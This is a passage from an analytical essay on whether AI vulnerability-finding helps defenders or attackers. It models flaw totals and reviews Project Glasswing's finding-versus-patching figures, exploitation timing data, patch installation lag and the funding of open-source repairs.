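|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 1,000 |
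| 50 | 50% | 100 |
| 150 | 50% | 300 |
| 150 | 5% | 3,000 |

If a software maker has 1,000 flaws in its code and goes from fixing 5% of them a year to fixing half, the total eventually falls to 100. But models also write code, and if faster coding triples the number of new flaws, the total settles at 300 instead. A maker that uses AI to write its code but not to check it would end up with 3,000.

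These changes take years. A product that starts with 1,000 flaws and begins fixing half of them annually has 550 after one year, 325 after two and about 130 after five. The maker fixes 500 flaws in the first year, ten times as many as before, but eventually goes back to about 50 a year because it can't keep fixing more flaws than its programmers create. A flood of patches is therefore a normal part of the transition and is weak evidence of how secure the product will end up.

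The model treats all flaws alike, although an attacker may need only one serious flaw. If the remaining 100 flaws include a few serious ones that are easy to find, customers gain little from removing the other 900. The model also keeps f constant, but in practice makers find the easy flaws first, and similar AI models keep missing the same ones. Repairs can introduce new flaws too.

The model's most important omission is that it doesn't separate finding flaws from fixing them, since f covers both. If models find half of a project's flaws each year but volunteers have time to fix only an eighth of those, f is about 6% and the total settles at 800, hardly better than before. The model also counts a flaw as gone once the maker has fixed it, even if no customer has installed the fix.

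### What happened to Glasswing's findings

Project Glasswing has produced the best public data on how far fixing vulnerabilities lags behind finding them. Anthropic (2026) published these totals for open-source software as of November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
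| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

In May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to them, or 6%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. The share reached 18% by the start of September, then fell to 12% over the next two months because the number of reports more than doubled while the number of patches rose by only half. At the recent pace of about 100 patches a month, clearing the 4,458 unpatched reports would take more than three and a half years, even if no new ones arrived.

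Checking candidate vulnerabilities is also slow. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on October 8, reports that Anthropic had over 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, the company had nearly 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but that rate covers only 17% of the candidates. It also counts duplicates, and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, as real, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Severity ratings have held up less well. Anthropic reported in May that of 1,752 findings Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed only 62.4% as that serious. The 89% agreement on severity in Anthropic's early sample of 198 reports now looks optimistic.

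The harshest public assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this count with Anthropic's figures. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, but maintainers had released patches for 629. The project has done better than VulnCheck's headline suggests, though 629 is still a small share of the findings.

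VulnCheck also interprets a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's definitions don't support this, because its ledger counts a finding as a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If somebody else had already reported the issue, the ledger lists the finding as "withdrawn", and only 419 findings had that status, for various reasons. VulnCheck's other evidence is that curl decided 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scans were not vulnerabilities. No person had checked those reports first, so they don't contradict a confirmation rate for checked findings. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, and the curl result is a warning that some of those may be false.

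These totals leave out many successful repairs. Cornelißen points out that they exclude flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. Cornelißen's small scanning project reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80%. It averaged eight findings per project, about the same as Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports alone can't explain the difference in fix rates. Cornelißen credits the checking that each finding gets before a maintainer sees it. The comparison is rough, because many of Anthropic's reports are recent and they probably cluster in a few large projects.

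Anthropic has responded by shortening its deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a high- or critical-severity flaw reported on or after January 1, 2027, and 45 days for other flaws. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. It says it is seeing more rediscovery and no longer believes a flaw will stay private for months.

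The risk of rediscovery is a reason to shorten the disclosure window, but only if the fix comes sooner too. If others take three months on average to find a flaw, there is a 63% chance that somebody finds it within 90 days and a 28% chance within 30. But publishing an unfixed flaw after 30 days tells everybody about it. Anthropic has serious flaws past its old 90-day deadline that it hasn't published. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days, and it will negotiate longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

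### Fixes that nobody has installed

A maintainer's patch still has to reach the people who use the software. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation*, Verizon's 2026 breach report found that organizations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The share of organizations that fully patched these flaws fell from 38% to 26%.

If organizations install fixes at a steady rate, a median installation time of 43 days means an average of 62. A typical customer of a product that ships 50 fixes a year then has about eight published but uninstalled fixes at any moment. If the maker ships 500 fixes in a year to clean up the product, the customer has about 85. The number of hidden flaws falls by almost half, but the number of publicly known holes in that customer's system rises tenfold, and those are much easier to attack because a model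 can work from the patch.

Makers bundle fixes into updates, so ten times as many fixes doesn't mean ten times as much work for customers. A customer who installs every update within days gets nearly all the benefit of the clean-up, but one who skips updates is worse off than if the maker hadn't fixed the flaws.

Published figures for how fast attackers move range from hours to months, mainly because they describe different sets of flaws.

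| Figure | What it measures | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Disclosure to first confirmed attack (Healey) | Unspecified |
| About 8 hours | Average time from disclosure to exploitation, 2026 (ThreatCluster) | Unspecified |
| 80 days | Median time from publication to known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine) | Flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 |
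| 43 days | Median time to fix (ThreatCluster) | Flaws known to be exploited |
| 243 days | Average time to patch (Healey) | Vulnerabilities in general |

An average of eight hours and a median of 80 days can both be right. If attacks that begin before disclosure count as negative times, a few zero-days that spies used for months can pull the average down to hours, while the typical exploited flaw is first attacked weeks after disclosure. The 80-day median covers only the small minority of flaws that somebody eventually exploited. It may have fallen from 120 days partly because disclosures rose. When there are many more new flaws, more of the flaws under attack will be new, even if no attacker works faster.

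The rest of VulnCheck's data shows little sign of a general speed-up in exploitation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as before. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

Ordinary patching is far too slow to stop the fastest attacks. With a median patching time of 43 days, 94% of organizations would still be exposed four days after a fix came out, and 28% after 80 days. Faster patching therefore helps a lot against the typical attack but hardly at all against one that starts within hours, unless the software updates itself.

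### What attackers exploited in 2026

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group compared vulnerability disclosures with known attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The table below gives the totals as monthly rates, using zero-day averages from *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026).

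| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | About 2.5 | About 7 |
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All others | 8.3 | 8.3 |

N-days account for about 60% of the increase, and high-risk flaws account for all of it. Google rates a flaw high-risk if attackers can use it reliably and widely without major obstacles, according to Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee (Greig 2026). So attackers have become quicker to use the most useful published flaws, while the rest of their activity has barely changed. Google says AI tools that analyze patches may be part of the reason.

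We would expect this pattern if models helped attackers most with known flaws, and it fits the evidence that n-day exploits became cheap first. Other explanations would also fit. There were more high-risk flaws to choose from, and defenders may have become better at noticing attacks.

Flaws that defenders find with AI can also help attackers. An AI agent from the security firm Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which companies use to manage their computers. Markovic reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI found let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes this mainly to researchers pointing their agents at sensitive software.

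Even so, attackers use only a tiny share of published flaws. Google saw attacks on 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck reports a much higher rate for flaws found by AI, 1.3% (14 of 1,061), because it keeps a broader list of exploited flaws. That list grew by nearly 500 in six months, and a third of the additions were in website software. Each rate can be compared only with others from the same list.

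By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, of which two (0.45%) were known to be exploited. With only two cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 1.6%, so it may not be lower than 1.3%. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind both counts, concluded from the first count that frontier models are "more likely to give cyber defenders an advantage" than attackers.

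### What the attack counts can't see

Garrity's conclusion is reasonable for flaws that people report, but the low exploitation rates are weak evidence about flaws that attackers find and keep secret. Suppose spies and criminals have used models to find 200 flaws and have secretly used 50 of them in attacks. None of the 200 would be among the 1,061 flaws VulnCheck counted, because nobody reported them, and the rate would still be 1.3%.

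Some attacks on reported flaws also go unnoticed. If defenders detect one exploited flaw in five, attackers have used about 70 of the 1,061. This undercount also affects flaws found without AI, so it doesn't by itself undermine the finding that attackers use AI-found flaws about as often as others.

The counts are also early. By VulnCheck's median, attackers first exploit half of the flaws they will eventually exploit more than 80 days after publication. If the typical AI-found flaw had been public for 80 days at the time of the count, the 14 would eventually grow to about 28. Markovic also reports that public records undercount AI-found flaws, because the records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a record.

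A better test would check whether the flaws that models find had already been used in attacks. Once a maker has patched such a flaw, its customers could search their old logs for attacks that used it before anyone reported it. If many of these flaws had been attacked before, the models would be finding what spies already hold. The test would miss some of the most important cases, because network equipment, which state groups prefer to attack, often keeps few useful logs. Mascellino reports that Google calls the confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend.

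### Who ends up protected

Anthropic remains optimistic that models will help defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever. Healey also allows that a great clean-up could leave far fewer flaws, but warns of "years of hell first".

He gives a precedent for both parts. He cites an estimate that worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, cost more than $250 billion in 2025 dollars between 1999 and 2004. Customers and officials then pushed Microsoft to improve Windows, and 8,500 of its employees stopped building new features for two months to retrain in security. The bad period ended partly because a single rich company owned most of the faulty code and could pay to fix it. Today's flaws are spread over thousands of products and projects, many of which have no such owner.

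In the stock model, a maker that starts fixing half its flaws each year needs about five years to get close to the new level. Browser makers may get there sooner. The 2026 figures, with more exploited flaws each month, are consistent with the start of a bad period, but we can't tell from them when it will end.

Organizations that install updates late will do worst during that period, even if every software maker does its job. Customers have to test each update and take systems offline to install it. With hosted software, the provider does this work and repairs one copy for all its customers. A small organization that struggles with updates could benefit more from moving to hosted software than from a better scanner.

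Healey expects AI to protect the "security one percent", who have big budgets and skilled staff, and those who rely on the major AI companies and platforms. He places industrial equipment, hospital devices, satellites, weapons and home routers outside this protection. Attacks on network equipment already fit this prediction. Mascellino reports that such equipment accounted for 14% of the flaws exploited in 2026, and Google rated more than 65% of those high-risk or critical.

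Protection may depend less on budget than Healey suggests. Open-weight models trail the best by about half a year, and searching for vulnerabilities is getting cheaper, so a hospital may soon be able to afford a capable model. But the hospital still can't change the code in its scanner. Only the manufacturer can, and it may earn nothing from fixing a machine it sold years ago. Healey's concern that other countries may have to buy their protection from American or Chinese companies is harder to answer, as the June cutoff showed.

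*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the balance between attackers and defenders isn't predetermined and will vary between tools. Its main warning is that the best models could cost so much to run that defenders can't afford to use them on everything they own, while an attacker has to pay for only one target.

That argument holds for some defenders but not others. A thorough search of the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000. For a software maker with 100,000 customers, the same search would cost 20 cents per customer, so cost favors defense for widely used products. A company that wanted to search its own 200 programs as thoroughly would need $4 million, while an attacker could search any one of them for $20,000. If prices fall a hundredfold, the company's bill drops to $40,000 and the problem mostly disappears. CNAS was writing in September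 2025, before prices fell most steeply, so its worry applies mainly to the newest and most expensive models.

CNAS also warns that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders can. A criminal whose exploit fails can move on to the next website, but a faulty patch can shut down customers' systems. Cheaper models don't remove this difference, which is one reason to expect patches to keep lagging behind the discovery of flaws.

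Taken together, the arguments point to different results for different systems.

| System | Who pays for the fix | Who installs it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers and supported phones | A large maker | Mostly automatic | Defenders gain early |
| Hosted business software | The provider | The provider | Defenders gain early |
| Business software and network equipment that customers run | The maker | The customer, often weeks later | Attackers gain until customers update faster |
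| Volunteer-run open-source code | Volunteers, with some donated help | Makers that use the code, then their customers | Depends on who funds repairs |
| Old routers, medical and industrial equipment | Often nobody | Often nobody | Attackers gain for as long as the equipment is in use |

### Paying for repairs

Finding more flaws and fixing them individually may never be enough. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues that software makers should treat each flaw as evidence of a weakness in their tools and change the tools so that the same kind of mistake can't happen again. Gaynor once helped a team whose program had a few hundred thousand lines of code and thousands of flaws, over 90% of them of two kinds. One kind came from building database queries by hand out of pieces of text. Instead of reviewing each query, the team wrote one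 safe function, moved every query to it and set up an automatic check that rejected any other method. This fixed thousands of flaws in a week or two, and they stayed fixed.

In the stock model, this approach removes a large batch of existing flaws and lowers a, the number of new flaws added each year. If a falls from 50 to 10 and f stays at 5%, the total settles at 200. A maker that kept adding 50 flaws a year would have to fix 25% of its flaws annually to reach the same total. Lowering a also protects against AI-written code, which could otherwise add flaws as fast as models find them.

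Gaynor concedes that many flaws don't have such a neat solution, but estimates that six of the ten most common causes of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 do. The harder objection is that overloaded maintainers have no time for big changes. Gaynor would make time by accepting slightly slower repair of individual flaws for a while. Anthropic's new 30-day deadline discourages this, because a volunteer with ten reports due this month will patch ten bugs rather than rebuild the part of the program that keeps producing them. Anthropic does promise to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project many findings, and to include a patch where it can.

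A company repairs its own systems much faster than volunteers can repair everyone's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports nearly 30 times as many fixes inside Anthropic's systems as the 629 patches made in open-source projects. An "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability, so the ratio may exaggerate the difference. But Anthropic could assign paid staff to its own issues and had full authority over the code.

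The open-source repairs wouldn't cost much by the industry's standards. If each of the 4,458 unpatched reports took one working day at $150 an hour, the work would cost about $5.3 million, not much more than Anthropic's April donation to open-source security groups.

People who know a project well enough to judge whether a patch is safe are scarcer than access to models that can draft one. Anthropic offers eligible maintainers six months of its top subscription for free, but this does little for those who already have more drafts than time to review them. Paying these maintainers to work full time would help more, especially in small projects where only one or two people can approve a change.
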